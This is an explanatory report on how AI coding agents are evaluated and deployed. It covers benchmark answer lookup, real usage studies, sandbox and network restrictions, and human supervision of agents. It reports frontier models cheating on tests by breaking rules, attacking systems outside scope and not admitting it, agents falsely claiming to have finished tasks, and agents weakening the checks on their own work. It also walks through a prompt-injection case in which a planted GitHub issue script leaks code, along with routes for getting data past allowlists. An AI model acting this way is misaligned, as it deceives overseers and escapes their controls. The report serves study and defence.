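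UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking tests with rules and a defined scope. AISI used a model to review trajectories and flag any action that broke a rule or left the scope as a shortcut to the goal. All five models it reported on did this in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

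These figures count attempts, and they cover attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for the answer as well as searching the internet for solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions most. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

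The figures of 0.1% in 2025 and 57% in 2026 don't establish a trend, because the benchmarks, prompts, counting methods and models all differ. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. Results for Claude Opus 5, which came out after Opus 4.8, also suggest this. In Dan and colleagues' open runs of Opus 5 on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, only 25 of 642 downloaded the task's own repository. Those runs used a different version of the tasks, so they don't prove that the newer model is less likely to do this.

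Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Researchers who want to know where an answer came from have to read the agent's commands and their output.

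### Is looking up an answer cheating?

Programmers look things up all the time, so a test without internet access might measure the wrong skill. If a library has a bug and its maintainers have already published a fix, a good engineer installs the new version or copies the patch. Writing a new fix would waste time and might introduce more bugs. Users would often want an agent to check for an existing solution, and a test that forbids this could favour agents that are worse at the job. Coding products increasingly include web search. *BeyondSWE* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for assuming that the repository contains the main information an agent needs, and its own tasks require outside knowledge.

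Benchmarks like SWE-bench are meant to recreate the situation when an issue was first reported, before a fix existed. CAISI notes that a coding agent in real use can't "peek ahead" to see how someone else solved the same problem. An agent's skill at finding old pull requests doesn't help a developer whose bug is new. Opus 4.8's 87.1% would be a fair estimate only for work where published fixes are about as easy to find as they are on SWE-bench Pro, which is unlikely for a company's private code.

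So what the agent looks up matters. For the date-parser bug, reading Python's documentation on dates or an explanation of leap years is ordinary research, while opening the pull request that fixed this parser is answer lookup. Kouremetis and colleagues make the same distinction for hacking puzzles, where an agent may read about a general attack technique but may not read a walkthrough of the puzzle it is trying to solve.

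Many pages help an agent without giving it the full solution. A forum thread might identify the faulty line but not the corrected code, and a changelog might mention only that version 2.4 accepts 29 February. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions by searching the web, sorts such leaks into three levels. At the lowest level, the search results reveal only that the question belongs to a benchmark. At the middle level, a page supplies context that narrows the search, and at the highest, it states the answer. A researcher can score a run as zero at the highest level with little argument, but the middle level calls for judgement.

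Researchers disagree about whether agents should be allowed to use the same git commands. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* bars agents from the commands that list and display past commits, and where it can't disable them, it counts any successful run that used one as a failure. Gui considers listing the full history honest work, because engineers do it routinely and may come across a later commit by accident. He also excuses an agent that reproduces a fix from memory, although that inflates a score just as copying does.

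Part of the dispute is over the word "cheating", which can describe a flaw in the test or misconduct by the agent. CAISI's *Background* takes the first view and counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model understood or the prompt said. By that standard, every lookup in Cursor's audit spoiled a measurement of bug-fixing ability. That doesn't mean Opus 4.8 disobeyed anyone, just as an agent with a search tool and no rule against searching breaks no instruction by using it.

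AISI's definition is closer to the second view because it depends on the task's rules and scope, though AISI says the label needn't imply an intent to deceive. For a developer deciding how far to trust an agent, the more worrying cases are those in which the agent ignored clear instructions. There is evidence of this under the sternest prompt, where 8.5% of runs still involved an attempt to cheat. Lookup rates from runs without such a rule can't show whether an agent would ignore one.

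### Tasks without a published answer

Evaluators who want to test agents with the web open can use tasks whose solutions aren't online. An agent can then read documentation, search forums and install packages as it would at work, but it can't find a fix to copy. Jain prefers private repositories, as in CursorBench, partly for this reason. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which is awkward when the company that owns the benchmark also sells one of the models tested on it.

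A benchmark that allows internet access needs solutions that are private or new, and keeping the scoring criteria secret isn't enough. Liu and colleagues withhold the criteria for 117 of DoGBench's 292 items, but they still have to cut the runs off from the internet because the pull requests behind those items are public.

Newly written tasks avoid the problem until someone posts the solutions online. The other 49 tasks in GameLogicBench take place in small games that Che and colleagues built for the benchmark, so agents have no original project to download. But agents have already found a copy of SWE-bench's answers on a mirror site, and the answers to a popular new benchmark could end up on one too.

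## Test tasks compared with the work people hand over

Blocking answer lookup makes a benchmark score a fairer measure of how well an agent does the benchmark's tasks, but those tasks differ from much of the work people give agents. In SWE-bench, the agent gets one written request, a prepared repository and a single attempt, and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. A developer with the date-parser bug might start with "29 feb crashes the import, fix it". She might reject the first patch because it changes an error message her customers rely on, ask for the same fix in a second file, and finally tell the agent to put the new version on the company's server. The goal changes during the work, the last step changes a live service, and nobody has written hidden tests for any of it.

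### Written issues and conversations

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs these sessions and links them to the code they commit. They are volunteers and early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, but the researchers work at Stanford, not for a company that sells an agent.

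The most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Git operations made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all the committed code and used the agent only for other help. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. An agent in a SWE-bench run gets no such feedback and so has no second chance, which makes the test harder than real use, although the much fuller instructions make it easier in another respect.

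In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of those fuller instructions. They compared 718 opening requests from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than the problem or the wanted feature, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The researchers then cut and reworded 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and ran seven models on both versions. Every model scored lower on the realistic version, with drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and averaging 6.4. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second.

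Telling the agent what the program should do raised its success on bug fixes by about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. Casual wording had little effect. The 6.4-point loss may be smaller in practice, because the hidden tests stayed the same and a shortened request can omit a detail they check. The agents had only one turn, whereas a real user would notice the mistake and mention it in the next message.

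*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has agents develop a program over several rounds of requests, with tests that accumulate. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds that started from a reference solution to the earlier rounds than when they had to keep building on their own code. Weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed when asked for a correction or broke something that had worked before. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), in which a simulated user answers the agent's messages, likewise found that better coding models aren't always better at working through a conversation.

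Recorded sessions are hard to grade directly. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that they often lack a version of the repository that anyone can recreate, a clear goal, or a result that shows whether the agent succeeded. It rebuilt 109 real conversations into tasks that have all three. Sessions that are hard to rebuild this way, such as those that depend on a company's live database, are probably also the least like existing tests.

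### What people use Claude Code for

The largest study of real sessions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session from its transcript as one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic compared these labels with automatic records of code changes, which showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

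Over the whole period, 26% of sessions were mainly about fixing something broken and 25% about building something new. Another 5% were about testing code or coordinating other agents. Operating software (deploying it, configuring it, running data pipelines or monitoring systems) made up 17%. Planning and exploring existing code made up 14%, and data analysis and writing 13%.

The mix of work changed quickly. Bug fixing fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to 20%. The total number of sessions was probably growing, so people may have fixed as many bugs as before. Still, by April a benchmark of bug fixes matched the main purpose of only about one session in five.

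The rise in operating work brings agents closer to live systems. When an agent fixes the date parser in a copy of the code, the fix affects nobody until someone releases it. To deploy the fix, the agent needs a network connection, a login to the server and permission to replace running software, and customers get the new version as soon as the command succeeds. Monitoring a service means connecting to it, and rerunning a data pipeline may overwrite real records. But the category also includes configuring a program on a laptop, so the 21% isn't the share of sessions on production systems.

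A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. An agent told to "get the new version running" therefore usually chooses the commands itself, although the user may have to approve them. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person takes part. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity.

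### How often sessions succeed

Anthropic also had a model rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, rather than about programming, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python can be rated an expert for specifying exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is rated a beginner.

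The strictest measure, "verified success", required a model to judge that the user had achieved the aim and the transcript to contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The rate was 15% for sessions rated novice and 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic adjusted these rates for the kind and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject, and whether the user had a software job.

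Most sessions were at least partly successful, even though the rate of verified success was low. Novices reached at least partial success 77% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher did so 91% to 92% of the time. The difference was more marked in sessions where something had gone wrong. Novices abandoned 19% of those sessions without a line of code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

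Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%, and each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software workers. The model could infer occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary in only about 70% of sessions.

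The link between expertise and success comes partly from how they are rated. One sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success is a passing test. A user who asks for tests can therefore raise both ratings without getting better code. Anthropic suspects a similar effect in managers' high success rate, since managers may just be more likely to say when they got what they wanted. Anthropic also could not practically check the ratings against human judgement at scale, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

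Anthropic didn't observe what happened after a session, so it doesn't know whether anyone used the code, whether it worked, or whether it was worth anything. Neither verified success nor a benchmark score measures safety.

Baumann and colleagues could also track whether agents' code was committed, because their logs include commits. In sessions where agents contributed code, 59.4% of the agents' code was committed, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. The researchers note that the higher share could reflect better code or less careful checking. In those sessions, a scanning program also flagged about 3.8 times as many security problems per committed line as in sessions where humans wrote all the code. Such scanners raise false alarms, but the result gives some reason to suspect less careful checking.

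### Agents under an organisation's restrictions

An agent can have more freedom in a test than in real use. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, agents normally have an open internet connection and run as root, the administrator account that can change anything in the container. A company might not give its own staff either of these. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested agents under such restrictions. They built Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds restrictions to an existing benchmark, and used it to run 12 models on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each at three levels of restriction.

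At the open level, agents had root access, unrestricted internet access and a writable disk. At the second level, they lost root access. The strictest level also limited them to 205 listed domains and a few writable folders. The researchers based this level on security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. They adapted the domain list, which includes GitHub and the main package sites, from the default for Claude Code on the web. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when a command failed.

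The table shows six of the 12 models. Cost is the average for one run through all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, open (%) | Success, no root (%) | Success, strictest (%) | Cost, open ($) | Cost, strictest ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 45.59 | 58.88 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 46.20 | 123.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 215.26 | 290.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 113.89 | 138.21 |
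| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 24.93 | 36.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 13.28 | 15.41 |

All 12 models succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level than at the open one. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. The researchers advise against ranking models by small differences because there were only three attempts per task.

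The average success rate across the 12 models fell from about 74% to 61% when the agents lost root access, and then only to 59% when the network and disk restrictions were added. The list still let agents download most of the packages they wanted, so the small second drop doesn't show that they hardly need the internet.

Part of the fall also comes from the tasks and their graders. Seven tasks are impossible at the strictest level, for example because they require installing a program in a folder the agent can't write to. Some graders also rejected valid work. In one task, agents built a database program in a permitted folder, but the grader checked only the usual system location and failed every attempt. When the researchers changed the grader to check both places, 80.6% of attempts passed. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

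The agents rarely gave up when a command failed. Almost all the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. To find out what caused the extra cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each of two tasks, 100 times at the open level and 100 times at the strictest. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, even though the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In nearly every case, the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. Runs that hit the network block had 10.5 refused requests on average, though some were automatic retries by package installers.

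A company could probably reduce the drawbacks of these restrictions by telling agents what they can't do, as Dan and colleagues did when they added facts about the environment to their tasks. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this. They measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how much protection the restrictions provide. Their employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the runs.

### From passing tests to merged code

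Tests check whether code behaves correctly in certain cases. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will cause problems elsewhere. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI models. The maintainers reviewed them as they normally would, without being told which ones came from a model.

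Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, which narrowed the gap from about 35 percentage points, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the automatic ones on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

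Some rejections were about style. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem despite passing the tests. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged the patches and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both estimates are rough, because SWE-bench has few long tasks.

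The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the review, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. But METR now considers its trial method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work.

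*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines 26,999 merged pull requests from real projects in June and July 2025, all but 2,574 of which came from agents. Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both a program's code and its deployment files, which control how a project tests, packages and releases the program.

The researchers tried to match each pull request that changed deployment files with one by the same agent that changed a similar number of code files but no deployment files. They left out about 30% because these changed too many code files to have a close match. In the larger of their two datasets, with 687 pairs, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours with deployment files and 3.5 hours without. After further adjustments, they estimated that including deployment files made merging take 3.24 times as long. But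 the median difference within pairs was only 0.84 hours, which suggests that long delays in some pairs account for much of the gap. The smaller dataset, with 80 pairs, showed no significant delay.

A quick merge is a sign of good code only if someone examined it. In the larger dataset, 79% of all the agents' pull requests were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, and in the smaller one, 49% were. Some of these authors may have checked the code themselves before submitting it. But agents' pull requests were also reviewed less often than human ones when they came from outside contributors who had no right to merge their own work. In that group, 63.6% of agents' pull requests got a review, compared with 82.7% of human ones.

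These figures may not describe current practice. They come from summer 2025, and OpenAI's Codex wrote more than three quarters of the agents' pull requests in the larger dataset, which had lost most of its Claude Code records. The study covers only merged work, so it can't show how often projects rejected agents' work.

The lack of review is most worrying for deployment files. Between 43% and 56% of the matched pull requests that changed both kinds of file went through with no outside comment or review, typically in about half an hour. Many of them edited the files that determine which checks a project's servers run on new code. An agent that changes those files can weaken the checks on its own work, even by accident, and maintainers then learn very little from a passing result.

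## Network access in the tools people use

A coding agent can deploy a program or overwrite a live database only if it can reach the systems involved. Researchers decide what the agent can reach in a benchmark run, while the maker of a product sets a default that the user can usually change. OpenAI, for example, explained in detail why it kept its Codex agent offline, and less than three weeks later it let users connect the agent to the internet.

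### How Codex went online

OpenAI launched Codex on 16 May 2025 as a cloud service whose containers had internet access during setup but not while the agent was running. On 3 June, chief executive Sam Altman announced that users could give the agent internet access. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes his warning that the option was "off by default and there are complex tradeoffs". The same day, OpenAI began offering Codex to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Until then, the only individual plan that included it was the more expensive Pro plan.

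OpenAI later gave its reasons in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). It had started with the network off to limit risks such as prompt injection while it gathered feedback. Users then told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. For instance, they might forget to install a dependency during setup, and an offline agent couldn't fetch it. In the date-parser example, a missing time-zone package could keep the tests from running. These are good reasons to offer the option, but they don't show that using it had become safer.

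### What the launch safety case depended on

A system card is a company's description of a model's safety tests and protections. OpenAI's card for the Codex launch covered four risks specific to the product and listed the closed network as a protection against three of them. The last column of the table below shows what changes when a user opens the network.

| Risk | Protections at launch | With the network on |
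|---|---|---|
| A user asks for something harmful | Closed network, safety training, monitoring | The agent can act against any online system it can reach |
| The agent makes a mistake | Closed network, file sandbox, user's review of the log and diff | Mistakes can affect remote systems |
| The agent falsely claims to have finished | Safety training, user's review | The same protections apply |
| A prompt injection misleads the agent | Closed network, file sandbox, safety training, user's review | The agent can read hostile pages and send data out |

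While Codex was offline, a user could ask it to write an attack program but couldn't have it attack anyone. With unrestricted access, preventing an attack depends on the model's refusal and on OpenAI's monitoring. In tests, the model refused 97% of synthetic malware requests and 98% of a set OpenAI's policy experts chose. Those requests were to develop malware, so the results are weak evidence that the model would refuse to take part in a live attack.

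When an agent makes an honest mistake, the file sandbox still protects the user's own computer, but the user's review becomes less useful. The user sees the diff after the agent has finished, so they can reject bad code but can't stop a command that has already deleted records from a remote database. The deletion would appear only in the log, not in the diff. Codex's cloud service limits this danger because, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it removes the secrets users have configured, such as passwords and access keys, before the agent phase starts. A password left in the repository would still be there.

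Prompt injection is the risk that changes most, because the closed network protected against it in two ways. It kept the agent away from hostile web pages, and if hostile text still reached the agent through the repository or a dependency, it stopped the agent from sending code to an outsider or damaging a remote system. With the network open, the main protections left are the user's review and the model's training, which led it to ignore injected instructions in 98% of OpenAI's tests. A careful reviewer might notice a backdoor in the diff, but can't undo a leak if the agent has already sent code to an outsider.

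Coding agents can falsely claim to have finished a task with or without network access. OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. After OpenAI penalised such claims in training, the agent correctly admitted failure in 85% of synthetic test cases, up from 15%.

The launch card therefore remained a fair account of Codex with its default settings, but much of its argument no longer applied to users who opened the network. For those users, the December 2025 addendum lists prompt injection, leaked credentials and code with licence restrictions as risks, and advises them to check the agent's output and limit the agent to trusted sites. Its section on network access has no test results, and its table of contents lists no test of Codex with the network on. The addendum does report a new test of destructive actions, in which scores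 rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. That test measures whether the agent preserves the user's changes and avoids destroying data, which matters whether or not the agent is online.

### Choosing what Codex can reach

In Codex's cloud service, users set network access separately for each environment. They can keep the network off, permit only the sites on an allowlist, or permit every site. An allowlist can start empty or with a preset called "Common dependencies", which contains 71 domains for downloading packages and hosting code. Users can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information. This blocks other types, such as POST and DELETE, which programs use to send data or change something on a server.

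OpenAI illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue. According to the issue, a script fails, and the reader should run it and report the output. The script sends the project's latest commit to an outside web address in a POST request. Codex opens the issue, runs the script to investigate the bug, and leaks the commit.

Either restriction would stop this script, since its destination isn't among the 71 preset domains and the method limit would block its POST request. But Willison points out that any of the 71 domains might offer a way to get data out, so he considers the limit on request types wise. Even with that limit, an attacker who knew about the restrictions could try to send data out in the web address of a request.

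By default, Codex commands on a developer's own machine have no network access. Changing one setting gives them unrestricted outgoing access. To restrict them to an allowlist, the developer must also turn on a network proxy, a separate feature that is off by default.

Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches a cache of web pages that OpenAI maintains, and users can switch to live pages or turn search off. The cache makes it harder for an attacker to put up a page and have an agent read it minutes later, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If the user starts Codex with the flag that removes both the sandbox and the permission prompts, search uses live pages by default.

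OpenAI marks the network setting with an "Elevated Risk" label. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says the label applies to features with risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address, most often prompt injection, and gives Codex's network access as an example. The label doesn't indicate how large the risk is. OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties, and may remove a label once it judges that the risks are under control.

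### Strangers' text on familiar sites

An allowlist controls which servers a coding agent can contact, but not who wrote the content it reads there. Even on well-known development sites run by reputable companies, other people write most of the content. Codex's preset list includes GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue or comment on a public project. It also includes the Python and JavaScript package registries, where anyone can publish a package with their own description, README file and code.

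Suppose the agent fixing the date parser has the "Common dependencies" preset and can only fetch data. It can still read a comment under the issue with instructions to install a package "to reproduce the bug", and then download that package. If the package contains malicious code, the code runs inside the sandbox with the agent's access to the project. Limiting request types doesn't prevent this, because the agent only has to fetch data. The same access would also let the agent look up answers, so even this restricted setting is quite different from a sealed run.

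Some permitted domains also let outsiders rent space. Cursor's *Security & Network* tells users to allow the exact Amazon storage address that its agents use for uploads. It warns against allowing every storage address in the same Amazon region, because a misled agent could then send data to any customer's storage there, including an attacker's. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which Anthropic publishes in full, allows every address under amazonaws.com, a wider range than the one Cursor warns about. Developers need these services because many projects keep packages and data on them, but such broad access may include storage that an attacker controls. Anthropic also routes this traffic through a security proxy meant to protect against malicious requests.

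### Defaults across products

The table shows the default settings in each maker's documentation. The dates matter because several products changed their settings during 2026.

| Product and date | Network for commands | Web tools and other routes | Files | Approval and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud (May–June 2026) | Off in the agent phase | Setup scripts have full access | A container with the user's repository | User reviews the log and diff |
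| Codex, local (June 2026) | Off | Search uses OpenAI's cache | Can write only in the workspace | Asks before using the network or editing outside the workspace |
| Claude Code, cloud (November 2026) | Package registries and other listed sites | GitHub and MCP connectors use separate routes | A virtual machine with a copy of the repository | A classifier, in auto mode |
| Claude Code, local (October–November 2026) | No sandbox limit | Web tools follow permission rules | Whatever the user's own commands can open | A classifier, in auto mode |
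| Cursor, cloud (April 2026) | Any site | Cursor's services and code hosts stay reachable in every mode | A virtual machine with the repository | Runs all commands without asking |
| GitHub Copilot, cloud (August 2026) | Package sources and other listed sites | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers | GitHub's environment for automated jobs | Pull request shows any blocked requests |

Codex's cloud agent is offline by default, while Cursor's can reach the whole internet. Cursor acknowledges that this open access, combined with running commands automatically, could let an attacker trick the agent into uploading the user's code. Users can restrict the agent to an allowlist, with or without Cursor's default domains. The April documentation says that Cursor's desktop agent needs the user's approval for every command, and its sandbox uses the same default domain list. When Cursor added network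 controls to that sandbox in version 2.5, users on its forum asked which sites were on the list, and the company then added it to the documentation.

By default, Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall with a recommended allowlist that includes package registries, container image sources and sites for downloading web browsers. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced controls that let users add sites, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off. If the firewall blocks a request, a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not setup steps, and GitHub cautions that a sophisticated attack may get past it.

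The strictest network setting in a product may still allow more access than a sealed test does. A Claude Code cloud session with network access set to "None" can still use GitHub and any connectors the user has turned on, because their traffic takes other routes. A connector to a company's chat system or database lets the agent affect other people even though its commands can't open a web page.

Anthropic also changed what these cloud sessions can do on GitHub. According to the July 2026 version of *Configure cloud environments*, an agent could push changes only to the branch it was working on. By November, Anthropic's proxy blocked branch deletions but no longer restricted which branches the agent could update, and the documentation advised users to set such limits on GitHub.

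Another change made it safer to give the agent access to outside services. In July, Anthropic had no dedicated store for secrets in cloud environments, but by November users could save a key for a service. A proxy adds the key to the agent's requests after they leave the virtual machine, so the agent never sees it. A misled agent couldn't leak the key, but it could still misuse the service. Adding a key also lets sessions reach that service even if their network setting would otherwise block it.

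On a developer's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. Anthropic's classifier normally allows read-only web requests, so an agent could run a command to look up the leap-year rules without prompting the developer for permission. With the sandbox on, commands can't contact a site until the user or the classifier approves it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands can still read almost every file on the computer by default, including those that hold cloud passwords and login keys.

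This broad read access makes the network limit more important. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. An agent that can read login keys and contact any site could send them to an attacker. An agent without file restrictions could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for searching the web and fetching pages follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of permitted sites doesn't limit them. The fetching tool does contact Anthropic's servers to check whether a domain is safe. Anthropic notes that restricting this tool to a few sites doesn't keep the agent to those sites, because it can still use curl.

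Claude Code can run commands outside the sandbox even when the user has turned it on. It does this by default if a required program is missing, or on Windows if the user hasn't installed a Linux layer. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also ask to run it again outside. Anthropic provides settings that turn off the retries and make Claude Code refuse to start without a working sandbox, but users have to enable these settings themselves.

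### How OpenAI sets up Codex for its own staff

In a May post, OpenAI (2026) describes how it configures Codex for its own employees. Codex can contact expected sites without asking, can't contact sites on a blocklist, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example configuration allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login site, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Web search uses only cached results, and employees have to keep the sandbox on.

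Codex also has rules for particular commands. Some let it look at pull requests or inspect running services outside the sandbox without asking, while others can block dangerous commands or require approval. A second AI agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. It can approve low-risk actions, and riskier ones if the employee has clearly authorised them.

An individual's default settings are tighter in one respect, because the user has to approve any command that needs the network. But the user can remove these limits with a single setting or flag. In OpenAI's tools, an organisation's administrators set requirements that employees can't override, so the organisation can know which limits apply to its staff. The defaults in a product's documentation are only the settings each user starts with.

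Codex can export logs of prompts, approvals, tool results and network requests, but this is off by default. OpenAI turns it on for its staff and includes the text of their prompts. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual on an employee's computer, an AI system checks the logs for what the employee asked and what Codex did. The security team uses this analysis to decide whether the action was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI also uses the logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, but the post doesn't include those figures.

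## How users supervise their agents

Even inside a sandbox, someone has to decide which actions a coding agent may take. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before each file edit or shell command. Anthropic has published two large datasets on how users responded. The February data suggest that experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent's work instead. The August data, which Anthropic published to justify letting a classifier decide which actions to allow, suggest that many users approve whatever they see.

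### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' programs use to call Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API data covers the agents of thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link their requests into sessions, so it examined tool calls one at a time. The researchers couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy limits, so Claude made the judgements, such as whether a human seemed to be involved.

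Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude run without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

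Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing a prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it to stop a mistake. A new user with the date-parser bug would approve the edit and then the test run. An experienced user might let both go ahead and step in only if the agent started to rewrite the whole calendar module.

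Other explanations fit the same numbers. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be people finding the setting they wanted all along, as Anthropic acknowledges. The analysis also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, and people that keen may have wanted a more independent agent from the start. Interruptions per turn could rise because experienced users set harder tasks, which need more human input. Auto-approval is also measured per session and interruptions per turn, so the two curves don't show that the people who turned off approvals also interrupted more.

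Interruptions are also rare in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. The interruption rate in Baumann and colleagues' independent logs was similar, at 4.5%.

When users do interrupt, they mostly want to correct the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports on why 203 developers intervened. Of these, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or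 destructive command.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Turn length and METR's time horizon

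The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

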